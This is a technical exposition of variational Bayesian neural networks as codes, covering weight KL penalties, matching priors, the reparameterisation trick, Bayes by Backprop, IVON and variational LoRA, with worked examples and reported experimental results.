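Papers on Bayesian networks also use "entropy" for the uncertainty in a network's predictions. In *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs*, Abdennadher and Garner (2026) start from a weight KL that contains the term −½ ln σ² for each weight, which comes from the posterior entropy. The entropy listed in their results instead measures the uncertainty in the network's prediction of the spoken word.

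### Weights without noise

Ordinary training produces one value for each weight, which amounts to a posterior of zero width. Once a posterior is narrow, halving its standard deviation adds almost exactly one bit to the weight KL. The KL is therefore infinite at zero width, and a point estimate has no finite code until someone chooses a precision for it.

*An Equivalence between Bayesian Priors and Penalties in Variational Inference* (Wolinski, Charpiat and Ollivier, 2020) handles this by treating a single value as a uniform distribution over an interval as wide as the machine precision ε. The entropy of this distribution is ln ε, so the description length of a weight with value μ is −ln P(μ) − ln ε. For a weight of 0.5, a precision of 0.001 and the same prior as before, this is 7.95 nats, or 11.5 bits. With a Gaussian prior, this is the crude code that gives weight decay, with ε as the grid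 spacing.

### Which penalties correspond to a prior

Wolinski and colleagues asked when an arbitrary penalty on noisy weights equals the weight KL for some prior, up to a constant.

Their theorem covers families of posteriors that keep their shape when the mean μ moves. Other parameters ν, such as the width, set the shape. The cross-entropy averages −ln P over the noise, which blurs it. To recover the prior from a penalty r, one has to account for the posterior entropy and then undo the blur, which amounts to a division of Fourier transforms:

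$$A_\nu(w) = -h(Q_{\nu}) - \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left[\frac{\mathcal{F}\,r_\nu}{\mathcal{F}\,\check{Q}_{0,\nu}}\right]\!(w).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $\check{Q}_{0,\nu}$ is the mirror image of the posterior centred on zero. Under some technical assumptions, a suitable prior exists exactly when $A_\nu$ is the same function $A$ for every noise width ν and $e^{A}$ has a finite integral. The prior is then proportional to $e^{A}$.

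For Gaussian posteriors, they tried penalties of the form a(σ²) + b(σ²)μ², where a and b can be any functions. Averaging w² over Gaussian noise gives μ² + σ², so undoing the blur turns μ² into w² − σ², and

$$A(w) = -\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2) - a(\sigma^2) + \sigma^2\,b(\sigma^2) - b(\sigma^2)\,w^2.$$

For σ to drop out, b must be a constant, written 1/(2σ₀²). Then a must equal σ²/(2σ₀²) − ½ ln σ², plus a constant. The result is the weight KL for a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ₀. The only remaining choice is the number σ₀, instead of the two functions a and b, and the posterior entropy must have a coefficient of one.

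This rules out some common penalties. Weight decay on the means of noisy weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior if the noise width is fixed, but if training also adjusts the width, the penalty lacks the entropy term and no prior matches it. Multiplying the whole weight KL by a coefficient β other than 1, as Hinton and van Camp did in the early stages of training, also breaks the condition. Dividing the resulting objective by β gives a variational objective with the original prior, in which every training label counts 1/β times. Hinton and van Camp started with β at 0.05, so each label counted twenty times.

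Wolinski and colleagues also used the correspondence to predict how strong a penalty should be, by requiring the prior's variance to match the usual variance of random starting weights, which is one divided by the number of inputs to a neuron. They tested this on two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using point weights and four penalties. The predicted strengths were about 3 to 100 times the best ones, most often about 10 times. The larger network lost little accuracy, reaching 93.28% with the predicted weight decay and 93.35% with a conventional, tuned one. The worst case was a penalty on groups of weights in the smaller network, where accuracy was 85.5% instead of 88.0%. A penalty can therefore be a genuine code length and still be too strong for the best accuracy. Wolinski and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian view may penalise too much.

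### When the entropy difference is the right answer

The drop from prior entropy to posterior entropy does equal the weight KL on average, given the right prior. Imagine training the same network on many data sets D from the same source, each of which produces its own posterior Q_D. Write Q̄ for the average of these posteriors. For any prior P,

$$\mathbb{E}_D\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_D\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_D\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_D\,\|\,\bar{Q}) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar{Q}\,\|\,P).$$

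Only the last term depends on the prior, and it vanishes when P = Q̄. So the average posterior is the prior with the shortest average code. With this prior, the average cross-entropy equals the prior's own entropy, and

$$\mathbb{E}_D\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_D\,\|\,\bar{Q}) = h(\bar{Q}) - \mathbb{E}_D\,h(Q_D) = I(w;D).$$

This is the mutual information between the weights and the data, which measures how much the weights reveal about which data set produced them.

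The one-weight example fits this exactly if the posterior has standard deviation 0.1 for every data set and its mean varies between data sets as a zero-mean Gaussian with variance 0.99. The average posterior is then the prior used in the table, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mutual information, which is the average penalty over data sets, is 2.303 nats. The penalty is 1.933 nats for a data set that puts the mean at 0.5 and 3.808 nats for one that puts it at 2.

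In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) proposed measuring a network's complexity by I(w;D) rather than by the number of weights. They split the expected training loss into several terms. One of these, which is subtracted, is the information the weights hold about the training labels that is irrelevant to the underlying distribution, so a network can lower its loss by memorising more of it. This information is hard to compute, but I(w;D) is an upper bound on it, so they add β·I(w;D) to the loss to offset it. The information needed to learn the underlying distribution stays bounded as the training set grows, while the information needed to memorise the labels grows in proportion to their number.

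Computing I(w;D) requires the average posterior over all possible data sets, which is not available in practice. Achille and Soatto instead use the KL divergence of the posterior from a fixed prior. By the equation above, this is on average at least as large as I(w;D).

When an image's label is random, the network can only memorise it. Memorising one of ten labels lowers the data loss by ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and should add at least as much information to the weights. Memorising should therefore lower the total loss when β is below 1, but never when β is above 1. Achille and Soatto trained three kinds of image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. As β increased, all three switched abruptly from memorising every label to learning almost nothing, at similar values of β just below 1. With real labels, the network fitted the data without much overfitting over a wide range of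 β above 1.

They also randomised a growing share of the labels for 30,000 images, with β fixed at 0.1. Making all the labels random increased the measured information by about 3 nats per image. This is the right order of magnitude, and an increase above 2.30 nats is unsurprising because the fixed prior overstates the mutual information. Only the increase is meaningful, because their prior is improper and leaves an arbitrary constant in the total.

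The overstatement can be much larger. Achille and colleagues trained a one-parameter toy model to estimate the mean of 100 random numbers, a case where they could estimate the mutual information directly. The bound they obtained from Gaussian noise and the curvature of the loss was orders of magnitude too high. They also warn against reading P and Q as beliefs about the weights. A trained network has definite weights, and in their approach both distributions are choices of code, so they call them the "pre-distribution" and "post-distribution".

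### Priors fitted to the data

The best prior in the previous section depends on the source of the data sets but not on the particular data set in the message. A prior fitted to the actual training set could, in the extreme case, equal the posterior of every weight, making the weight KL zero. But the receiver would still know nothing about the weights, so the sender would have to transmit the whole prior first.

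How much this matters depends on the number of fitted values. Hinton and van Camp fitted only a few. Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo (2019), in *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes*, fitted one per weight. They first trained an ordinary network, then centred each weight's prior on its trained value, with a variance of 1. The weight KL therefore leaves out the description length of those trained values and measures only the noise and any later movement away from them.

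This worked well as a training method. On a video classification task, a Bayesian network with about 171 million parameters reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for the ordinary network and 2.9% for a Bayesian network started from random values. Some of the improvement may not come from the prior, because Krishnan and colleagues also started the posterior means at the trained weights. However, their weight KL isn't the length of a message that includes the network.

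Fitting the prior during training can harm the results, even when the prior has only a few parameters. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, got worse results when they adjusted the prior by gradient descent. They attribute this to the prior, with its few parameters, adapting much faster than the posterior, which has many. The prior fits the poor weights from the start of training, and the penalty then discourages movement away from those values. They kept the prior fixed during training and chose its settings by cross-validation where possible.

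### The same function at a different price

Most modern networks contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network still computes the same function. The weight KL can change greatly, though, because this rescaling moves the weights but not the prior, whereas a change of units moves both.

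Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, give an example with one hidden unit and two weights, in which each weight's noise has a standard deviation equal to the weight's size. If both weights are 1 and the prior has standard deviation 1, multiplying the first weight by k and dividing the second by k gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = k^2 + \frac{1}{k^2} - 1.$$

The pair takes 1 nat to encode at k = 1 and 99 nats (143 bits) at k = 10, although the predictions are identical. The entire increase comes from the cross-entropy, because one weight's posterior entropy rises by ln k and the other's falls by the same amount, leaving their total unchanged.

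Training with the full variational objective pushes the weights toward the scaling with the smaller KL, because the data term does not depend on k. The problem is more serious when someone calculates the KL for a network that has already been trained without it. Rouchouse and colleagues did this to obtain PAC-Bayes bounds, which use the weight KL to limit a noisy network's error on new data. Searching for the best rescaling typically made the KL about four times smaller and the bounds about half as large. Some bounds fell from above 100% error, where they are uninformative, to below it. In principle, the KL can be made even smaller by computing it between distributions over a representation that all rescaled copies share, but this KL has no closed form in general, even when the prior and posterior are Gaussian.

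Fitting the prior doesn't remove the dependence on scale. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, study a method that puts a Gaussian around the trained weights, with a width based on the curvature of the loss, and fits the width of the prior to the training data. They derive a formula for the fitted prior of a network with one hidden unit. When both weights are 1 and the squared inputs sum to ten times the noise variance, the fitted prior has a standard deviation of 1.43. Tripling the first weight and dividing the second by three leaves the predictions unchanged, but it raises this standard deviation to 3.02 and changes the estimated uncertainty of the predictions.

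They address this by rescaling every hidden unit to a standard balance between incoming and outgoing weights before fitting the prior. They prove that all rescaled copies of a network then get the same prior width and uncertainty. Achille and Soatto instead make the noise proportional to each weight and choose a scale-invariant prior. Their penalty depends only on the relative size of the noise, which rescaling doesn't change, but this choice also leaves the arbitrary constant in their totals.

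## Training weight distributions with the reparameterisation trick

The reparameterisation trick makes the variational objective usable by gradient descent in networks of any depth. Hinton and van Camp could calculate the expected data term only for networks with one hidden layer. The trick instead gives a random estimate of that term's gradient that is correct on average. Usually only the data term needs the trick, because the KL divergence between Gaussian weight distributions already has an exact gradient.

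### Random codes in an autoencoder

In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) used the trick to train a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network and a decoder network. The encoder turns an image into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of a few latent variables z. The model draws z from these Gaussians, and the decoder reconstructs the image from z. The loss for one image has the same form as the variational objective for weights. It is the average description length of the image given z, plus the KL divergence of z's distribution from a fixed Gaussian prior.

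Training the encoder requires knowing how the reconstruction would change if μ or σ changed slightly. But if a random number generator returns z = 0.83, that number has no derivative with respect to the generator's settings. Kingma and Welling separated the randomness from μ and σ by drawing ε from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then computing z = μ + σε. The distribution of z is the same as before, but z is now an ordinary function of μ and σ, with derivatives 1 and ε. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients layer by layer, can therefore continue through the sample into the encoder.

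An older method, the score-function estimator, doesn't need a differentiable sample. It multiplies the loss at each sampled z by the derivative of ln Q(z), which shifts probability towards samples with a low loss. Its estimates are also correct on average, but Kingma and Welling considered it impractical because its variance is very high. With their estimator, one draw per image was enough if each training step averaged over about 100 images.

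### The same step for weights

An appendix by Kingma and Welling extends the derivation to a network's weights, though they left experiments on this for later. Each weight becomes

$$w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The standard deviation σ must stay positive, so training adjusts an unrestricted number ρ and computes σ from it, as either e^ρ or ln(1 + e^ρ) (softplus). The gradient for ρ is the gradient for σ multiplied by dσ/dρ.

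Write L(w) for the data cost in nats when the weight is w. Averaging L over the posterior is the same as averaging it over ε:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L(w)] = \int L(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varphi(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. On the right, μ and σ appear only inside L, because φ is the same whatever their values. For a smooth L, we can therefore take the derivative inside the integral:

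$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[L(w)] = \mathbb{E}\big[L'(w)\big], \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[L(w)] = \mathbb{E}\big[L'(w)\,\varepsilon\big].$$

For a single draw of ε, L′(w) and L′(w)ε are unbiased estimates of the gradients for the mean and the width, meaning that their averages over many draws give the true gradients. Backpropagation already computes L′(w) for a network with its weights set to w, so one backward pass gives both estimates. They remain unbiased if L covers only a random part of the training set, scaled up to the full size.

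With a Gaussian prior and posterior, the exact slopes of the weight KL are then added without any sampling.

Each image has its own latent variable z, with its own noise ε and KL term, but all the images share the weights. The weight KL therefore counts once for the whole training set, and a single draw of the weight noise changes the loss on every image.

### A quadratic example

Suppose a network has one weight, its data cost is 50(w − 1)² nats, and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variational objective is then

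$$F(\mu,\sigma) = 50\big[(\mu-1)^2+\sigma^2\big] + \tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1\big) - \ln\sigma.$$

The sampled gradients are

$$g_\mu = 100(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-1) + \mu, \qquad g_\sigma = 100(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-1)\,\varepsilon + \sigma - \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

In each case, the first term comes from the data and the rest comes from the exact KL. The table shows two possible draws when μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2.

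| ε | Sampled weight | Slope of the data cost | Gradient for μ | Gradient for σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −30 | −29.5 | −34.8 |
| −1 | 0.3 | −70 | −69.5 | 65.2 |
| Exact gradient | | | −49.5 | 15.2 |

Both draws correctly move μ upwards, but the first would increase σ, while the second would decrease it, as the exact gradient does. The gradients from these two draws average to exactly the right values because the loss is quadratic. With ordinary random draws, the average only approaches those values as the number of draws grows.

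Since ε has mean 0 and variance 1, the expected gradients are 101μ − 100 and 101σ − 1/σ. Both are zero at

$$\mu = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.990, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.0995.$$

The weight KL there is ½ ln 101 − 0.005, or about 2.30 nats (3.32 bits). The expected data term is 0.50 nats, for a total of 2.80 nats. If the weight's distribution equalled the prior, the weight KL would be zero but the expected data term would be 100 nats.

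The sampled gradients remain noisy at the optimum. The gradient for μ averages zero there, but its standard deviation is about 10, so training with a fixed step size would keep fluctuating around the solution. Shrinking the steps over time or averaging over more draws reduces the fluctuation.

The score-function estimator is much noisier on the same problem. At μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, both methods estimate a data gradient of −100 for the mean, but the standard deviation of the estimate is 10 with the reparameterisation trick and about 534 with the score function. The score-function estimator would need to average about 2,850 draws to be as precise as one draw with the trick.

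### Graves and the squared gradient

Alex Graves trained noisy weights by sampling in 2011, two years before the variational autoencoder. In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, his gradient for the mean is the same as the one above. For the width, he started from an identity that holds for Gaussian noise:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[L(w)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[L''(w)\big] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[L'(w)^2\big].$$

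The equality is exact, but second derivatives take a lot of computation in a large network, so Graves replaced them with squared first derivatives. He noted that the substitution is exact only when the network models the data perfectly. Otherwise it is biased, and drawing more samples doesn't remove the bias.

If we treat the quadratic loss as a single training case, the correct gradient for σ² is always 50. At μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, the squared version averages 1,450, so it narrows the noise far too quickly. At the optimum, it averages the correct 50. In this example, the bias distorts the training path much more than the final solution.

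Graves tested the approximation by training a recurrent network with 139,536 weights to transcribe speech sounds (phonemes) from TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences. The error rate was 27.1% with no penalty and 27.4% with fixed weight decay. Adding noise of a fixed width to the weights reduced it to 25.4%, and training the widths along with a Gaussian prior reduced it to 23.8%. The total description length was 0.286 times that of a uniform code for the phonemes, and the weights took an average of 0.53 bits each.

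He refitted the Gaussian prior's mean and variance after every update. This did no obvious harm when the weights were noisy, but with noise-free weights the prior became extremely narrow and the error rose to 35.1%. A likely reason is that the fitted variance includes the noise of the weights, which stops the prior from shrinking so far.

Graves also used the noise to decide which weights to remove. A weight whose mean is small compared with its standard deviation is often close to zero, so he deleted every weight for which |μ|/σ fell below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 removed 78% of the weights and raised the error only slightly, from 23.8% to 24.0%. Retraining the remaining weights reduced it to 23.3%.

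### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell and colleagues removed the bias by using the reparameterisation trick for the width as well. They called their algorithm Bayes by Backprop. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a separate ε for every weight.
2. Compute w = μ + ln(1 + e^ρ)·ε.
3. Compute f = ln Q(w) − ln P(w) − ln P(labels | images, w).
4. Find the gradients of f with respect to μ and ρ, including their effect through w.
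5. Move μ and ρ a small step against these gradients.

The first two terms of f are a one-sample estimate of the weight KL. Blundell and colleagues sampled the KL because it has no closed form for their prior, a mixture of two zero-mean Gaussians, one much narrower than the other. The narrow one suits the many weights near zero, and the wide one allows some large weights. Hinton and van Camp trained with an upper bound on the KL for a mixture prior, while sampling gives an unbiased estimate of its exact value.

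Estimating the KL term by sampling adds some noise, but often very little. In the quadratic example, sampling would change the KL term's contribution to the gradient for μ from μ to μ + σε, and the data term's contribution already contains 100σε. Blundell and colleagues found that using a closed form for the KL, where one existed, made no difference to performance.

The algorithm also has to divide the KL correctly between minibatches, the small groups of examples that each training step uses. The sender transmits the weights once, so one pass through the data should include the KL once. Graves gave each of B minibatches a share of 1/B. With 50,000 digits in minibatches of 128, that is 1/391 of the KL per step. Someone who included the whole KL at every step would make the penalty 391 times too strong. Blundell and colleagues instead found it useful to give minibatch i out of M the share

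$$\pi_i = \frac{2^{M-i}}{2^M-1}.$$

The first minibatch then gets about half of the KL, the second about a quarter, and so on, with the shares still adding up to one. During each pass through the data, the main influence on the updates shifts from the prior to the data.

The method was tested on MNIST using networks with two hidden layers. The table gives the percentage of test digits that each network misclassified. Dropout, a common regularisation method, switches off random units during training.

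| Method | 400 units per layer | 800 units per layer | 1,200 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| Dropout | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Noisy weights, single Gaussian prior | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| Noisy weights, mixture prior | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.32 |

The method's performance depended heavily on the choice of prior. With a single Gaussian, the two larger networks did worse than with no penalty, even though the gradients were unbiased. With the mixture, the method performed about as well as dropout but needed roughly twice as much computation per step.

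Many of the weights were unnecessary. Blundell and colleagues took a trained network with 2.4 million weights and set those with the lowest |μ|/σ to zero. Removing three quarters of the weights left the error unchanged at 1.24%. Removing 95% raised it to 1.29%, and removing 98%, which left 48,000 weights, raised it to 1.39%. The number of remaining weights isn't a description length, because it doesn't account for how precisely each one must be stated.

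### Separate noise for every example

An unbiased gradient can still be too noisy to be useful. Averaging over a larger minibatch normally helps, but it helps much less when all the examples share one draw of the weights. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, showed why. For a training set of N examples and minibatches of M, the variance of the estimated data cost is

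$$N^2\left(\frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}[L_i] + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Cov}[L_i, L_j]\right),$$

where L_i is the cost of one example. The first term shrinks as M grows, but the second doesn't, because an unlucky draw of the weights affects every example together. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.1, increasing the minibatch from 100 to 1,000 examples reduces the bracket only from 0.109 to 0.101.

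Drawing new weights for each example would make the covariance zero, but it requires an enormous number of random draws. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights. Kingma and colleagues avoided this by sampling each unit's total input instead of its weights. For given inputs a_i, this total is exactly Gaussian, so one can draw it directly:

$$b = \sum_i a_i\mu_i + \sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2}\;\zeta, \qquad \zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

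This method, called the local reparameterisation trick, reduces the random numbers the layer needs per example from a million to 1,000. It leaves the expected description length of the data unchanged, because that length is a sum over examples and each example's outputs still have the right distribution.

Hinton and van Camp used the same mean and variance, but their calculation failed at the second hidden layer. In this method, the first layer passes on sampled values, so the second layer's inputs are fixed for that draw and its totals are again exactly Gaussian. The method requires independent weights, each used only once per example. In a convolutional or recurrent network, the same weight contributes to several totals, so drawing those totals independently would no longer be exact.

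Kingma and colleagues measured gradient variance in an MNIST network with three hidden layers, using minibatches of 1,000. After ten passes through the data, the variance in the top layer was 49,000 with one shared draw of the weights, 14,000 with a separate draw per example and 7,800 with the local reparameterisation trick. Each pass took 7.4 seconds with the local trick and 1,635 seconds with separate draws per example.

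The local trick always leaves some gradient noise. After 100 passes, the gradient variance in the bottom layer was 110 with the trick and 9 with no weight noise. Kingma and colleagues also found that if σ grew much larger than |μ|, training got stuck because the gradients were too noisy to bring σ back down. They solved this by capping σ at |μ|.

### Jumps and discrete weights

The trick requires each random weight to be a differentiable function of trainable parameters and of noise with a fixed distribution. Kingma and Welling list many suitable families besides the Gaussian, including the uniform, Laplace and logistic distributions. The loss must also change continuously with the weight, though it can have kinks, such as those produced by ReLU units.

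For example, suppose the loss is 1 when w is positive and 0 otherwise, and w has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected loss is the probability that w is positive, which rises by about 0.40 per unit of μ. But the slope of the loss is zero at every sampled w, so the trick gives a gradient estimate of zero. Noise does smooth out the jump, as Hinton and van Camp found for threshold units, but they calculated the smoothed average directly.

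The sampled gradient also vanishes if a network rounds its noisy weights before using them, because the loss becomes piecewise constant. The trick therefore doesn't provide a gradient for a count of bits, and methods that penalise rounded weights often replace rounding with noise during training.

Discrete weights have this problem by their nature. Consider a gate that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. One can write it as a function of p and a uniform random number u, equal to 1 when u is below p, but this function jumps. The score-function estimator still works, with all its variance. The usual alternative is to replace the gate with a continuous variable:

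$$z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\phi + \ln u - \ln(1-u)}{\tau}\right), \qquad u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1).$$

Here φ is trainable, and the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As the temperature τ approaches zero, z approaches a hard gate that is open with probability sigmoid(φ).

The gradient is then unbiased for the relaxed loss, but not for the original one. Suppose the loss is (z − ½)². A hard gate gives a loss of ¼ whether it is open or closed, so the expected original loss doesn't depend on the probability that the gate is open. With τ = 1, the relaxed loss averages 0.083 when that probability is ½ and 0.102 when it is ¾, so gradient descent moves the probability towards ½. A lower temperature reduces this bias but makes the gradient noisier, because the derivative of z with respect to φ, z(1 − z)/τ, is then almost zero for most draws and as high as 1/(4τ) for a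 few.

### IVON and large networks

Bayes by Backprop did not scale well. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that many researchers concluded variational training could not give both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) attributes much of this belief to using ordinary optimisers on the variational objective, and recommends natural gradients. These measure a step by how much it changes the distribution, rather than the numbers μ and σ. For example, a shift of 0.1 in the mean changes a narrow distribution much more than a wide one.

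Shen and colleagues built an optimiser on this idea, called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It resembles Adam, the optimiser that most researchers use for language models. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. IVON also keeps two, but the second, h, estimates the curvature of the loss. It then calculates the width from the curvature instead of training it separately:

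$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h+\delta)}},$$

where λ is normally the number of training examples and δ sets the strength of weight decay. In the quadratic example, λ = 1, h = 100 and δ = 1, which gives the correct width of 1/√101.

IVON estimates the curvature from the same sampled gradient that it uses for the mean:

$$\hat h = L'(w)\,\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

This estimate follows from the reparameterisation trick, and its average is the second derivative that Graves had to approximate. For the two draws in the table above, it gives −150 and 350, which average to the true curvature of 100. Single estimates are very noisy and can be negative, so IVON averages them over very many steps and adds a correction that keeps h positive.

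One draw of the weights per step is often enough. With several draws, the program adds each one's gradient and curvature estimate to a running average and then discards the draw, so it never has to store several copies of the network. Different processors can also use different draws.

Shen and colleagues trained three GPT-2 language models from scratch on about 49 billion tokens (pieces of text). They compared perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The largest model, with 773 million weights, reached 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, a standard version of Adam. The two smaller models also did slightly better with IVON. On ImageNet, a large image classification task, a network trained with IVON reached 77.5% accuracy when it averaged predictions over 64 draws of the weights and 77.3% when it used only the mean weights. AdamW reached 75.2%, and stochastic gradient descent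 with momentum reached 76.6%.

They also compared ways of estimating the curvature on a small CIFAR-10 network. Squaring each example's gradient separately gave 92.4% accuracy and used 645 MB of memory. The estimate from the reparameterisation trick gave 92.6% and used 363 MB. Squaring the minibatch's average gradient used no more than 363 MB, but gave only 88.8% accuracy.

IVON took 23% and 19% longer to train than Adam on the two language models that Shen and colleagues timed, although they describe its computational requirements as nearly identical to Adam's. IVON is also sensitive to the starting value of h, which sets the initial width of the noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.7% when h started at 0.5, but 9.9%, no better than guessing, when it started at 0.001. IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a common technique in image networks. For language models, Shen and colleagues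 limited the size of each update, so the steps no longer follow the exact gradient on average.

Tuning can matter even in tiny networks. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) tested 160 combinations of IVON's settings on an 83-weight network trained on 200 examples, and reports a different kind of failure at each of three learning rates. The paper proposes a competing method that needs no learning rate, so there was an incentive to find failures. Gradient noise also still limits training at a larger scale. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) improved a 125-million-weight GPT-2 model by adding a noise-reducing correction to IVON, but tripling the minibatch gave similar results for the same amount of computation.

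### Noisy adapters for language models

Much of the recent work adds noise to only a small part of a language model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a trained model's weight matrices fixed and adds to each one the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Only B and A change during further training, so a variational method needs distributions for far fewer weights. The weight KL then measures the description length of only the change to the model, for a receiver who already has the original.

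The simplest approach is to train B and A with IVON. *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) did this with a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights. Compared with AdamW, IVON improved accuracy by 2.8% and calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, by 4.6%. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) applied the same method to Llama-3.2-3B, and *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) used IVON's weight noise to generate more varied answers during reinforcement learning. In both cases, λ controls the amount of noise, and lowering it produces more varied outputs.

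With a more flexible posterior, part of the KL usually has to be estimated from samples. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) generates A and B from smaller random matrices, whose distribution is a Gaussian transformed by an invertible network. It estimates the KL of the small matrices from samples and calculates the rest exactly. Training took about 1.2 times as long as ordinary LoRA, and calibration error fell by up to 84% on models with 7 to 30 billion weights. However, the method also trains parts of the prior's covariance, and a receiver would need those values before the KL could count as a complete description length.

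Discrete choices again require relaxation. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adds no noise to B and A, but uses gates that switch each column of B and the matching row of A on or off together. The KL between the gates' trained and prior probabilities has an exact formula, so it needs no sampling. The data term uses the relaxed gates described above, so training fits the data with partly open gates, while the KL and the final predictions assume gates that are fully open or closed.

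*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) trains whole networks from scratch, writing each weight matrix as a product of two thin noisy matrices. The entries of the thin matrices have independent noise, but many of the resulting weights share factors, so the method captures some of the correlations that a mean-field posterior leaves out. It also requires fewer trainable parameters. Toure and Stephens use the mixture prior of Blundell and colleagues and estimate the KL by sampling, calculating it for the thin matrices rather than the full weight matrix. With an ordinary Gaussian prior on the full matrix, the KL would be infinite, because a random draw from that prior has zero probability of being such a product.

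## How many bits the variational code saves in practice

In 2018, Blier and Ollivier measured the description lengths that variational training produces on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The variational code took fewer bits than the bare labels, but two to six times as many as a code that sends no weights, even though variational training minimises a description length directly.

### Four ways to send the labels

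Blier and Ollivier compared codes for sending the labels to a receiver who already has the images. The uniform code encodes every label with the same number of bits, without a network. For the variational code, they trained mean-field Gaussian posteriors. The prequential code sends the labels in blocks and retrains the network between blocks.

The comparison covers three versions of the two-part code. The first stores every weight in 32 bits. The second uses networks that other researchers had pruned and rounded to save space. The third trains only within a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights. The receiver can regenerate the subspace from a seed, so the sender transmits only the network's coordinates within it. On MNIST, 290 coordinates were enough for 90% accuracy, which takes 9,280 bits at 32 bits per coordinate.

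| Code | MNIST, thousands of bits | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10, thousands of bits | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
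| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures count only the bits for the weights, not the bits needed to correct the network's errors. This matters most for the random subspace on MNIST, where the two-part code looks shorter than the variational one. The network gets one digit in ten wrong, and at half a bit for each of the 60,000 training labels, the corrections would add 30,000 bits.

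The paper's variational figures are inconsistent. Elsewhere, Blier and Ollivier give 24,100 bits and 95.5% accuracy for MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy for CIFAR-10. The codes rank in the same order with either set of figures.

The rows of the comparison also differ in architecture, because each shows the network that suited its code best. The variational code did best with small convolutional networks, and the prequential code with much deeper ones that also used dropout and, on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation and artificially varied copies of the training images. Some of the gap therefore comes from the networks. But Blier and Ollivier were free to use large networks with the variational code too, and small ones gave shorter codes.

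The variational code did pass one test, on MNIST images with random labels. Random labels can't be compressed, and the description length correctly settled at the uniform code's length, with no information in the weights. Ordinary training can fit such labels perfectly, which looks like learning if one checks only the training error. With the true labels, the total description length was well below the uniform length, and about half of it went to encoding the weights.

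### A code with no weights in it

A prequential code is easiest to follow with a model simpler than a network. Suppose the sender has eight labels, each A or B, and no images. The sender and receiver agree to predict each label from the earlier ones, giving A a probability of (number of As so far + 1)/(number of labels so far + 2).

| Label | As and Bs so far | Probability of this label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
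| A | 0 and 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| A | 1 and 0 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| A | 2 and 0 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| B | 3 and 0 | 1/5 | 2.32 |
| A | 3 and 1 | 4/6 | 0.58 |
| A | 4 and 1 | 5/7 | 0.49 |
| A | 5 and 1 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| A | 6 and 1 | 7/9 | 0.36 |

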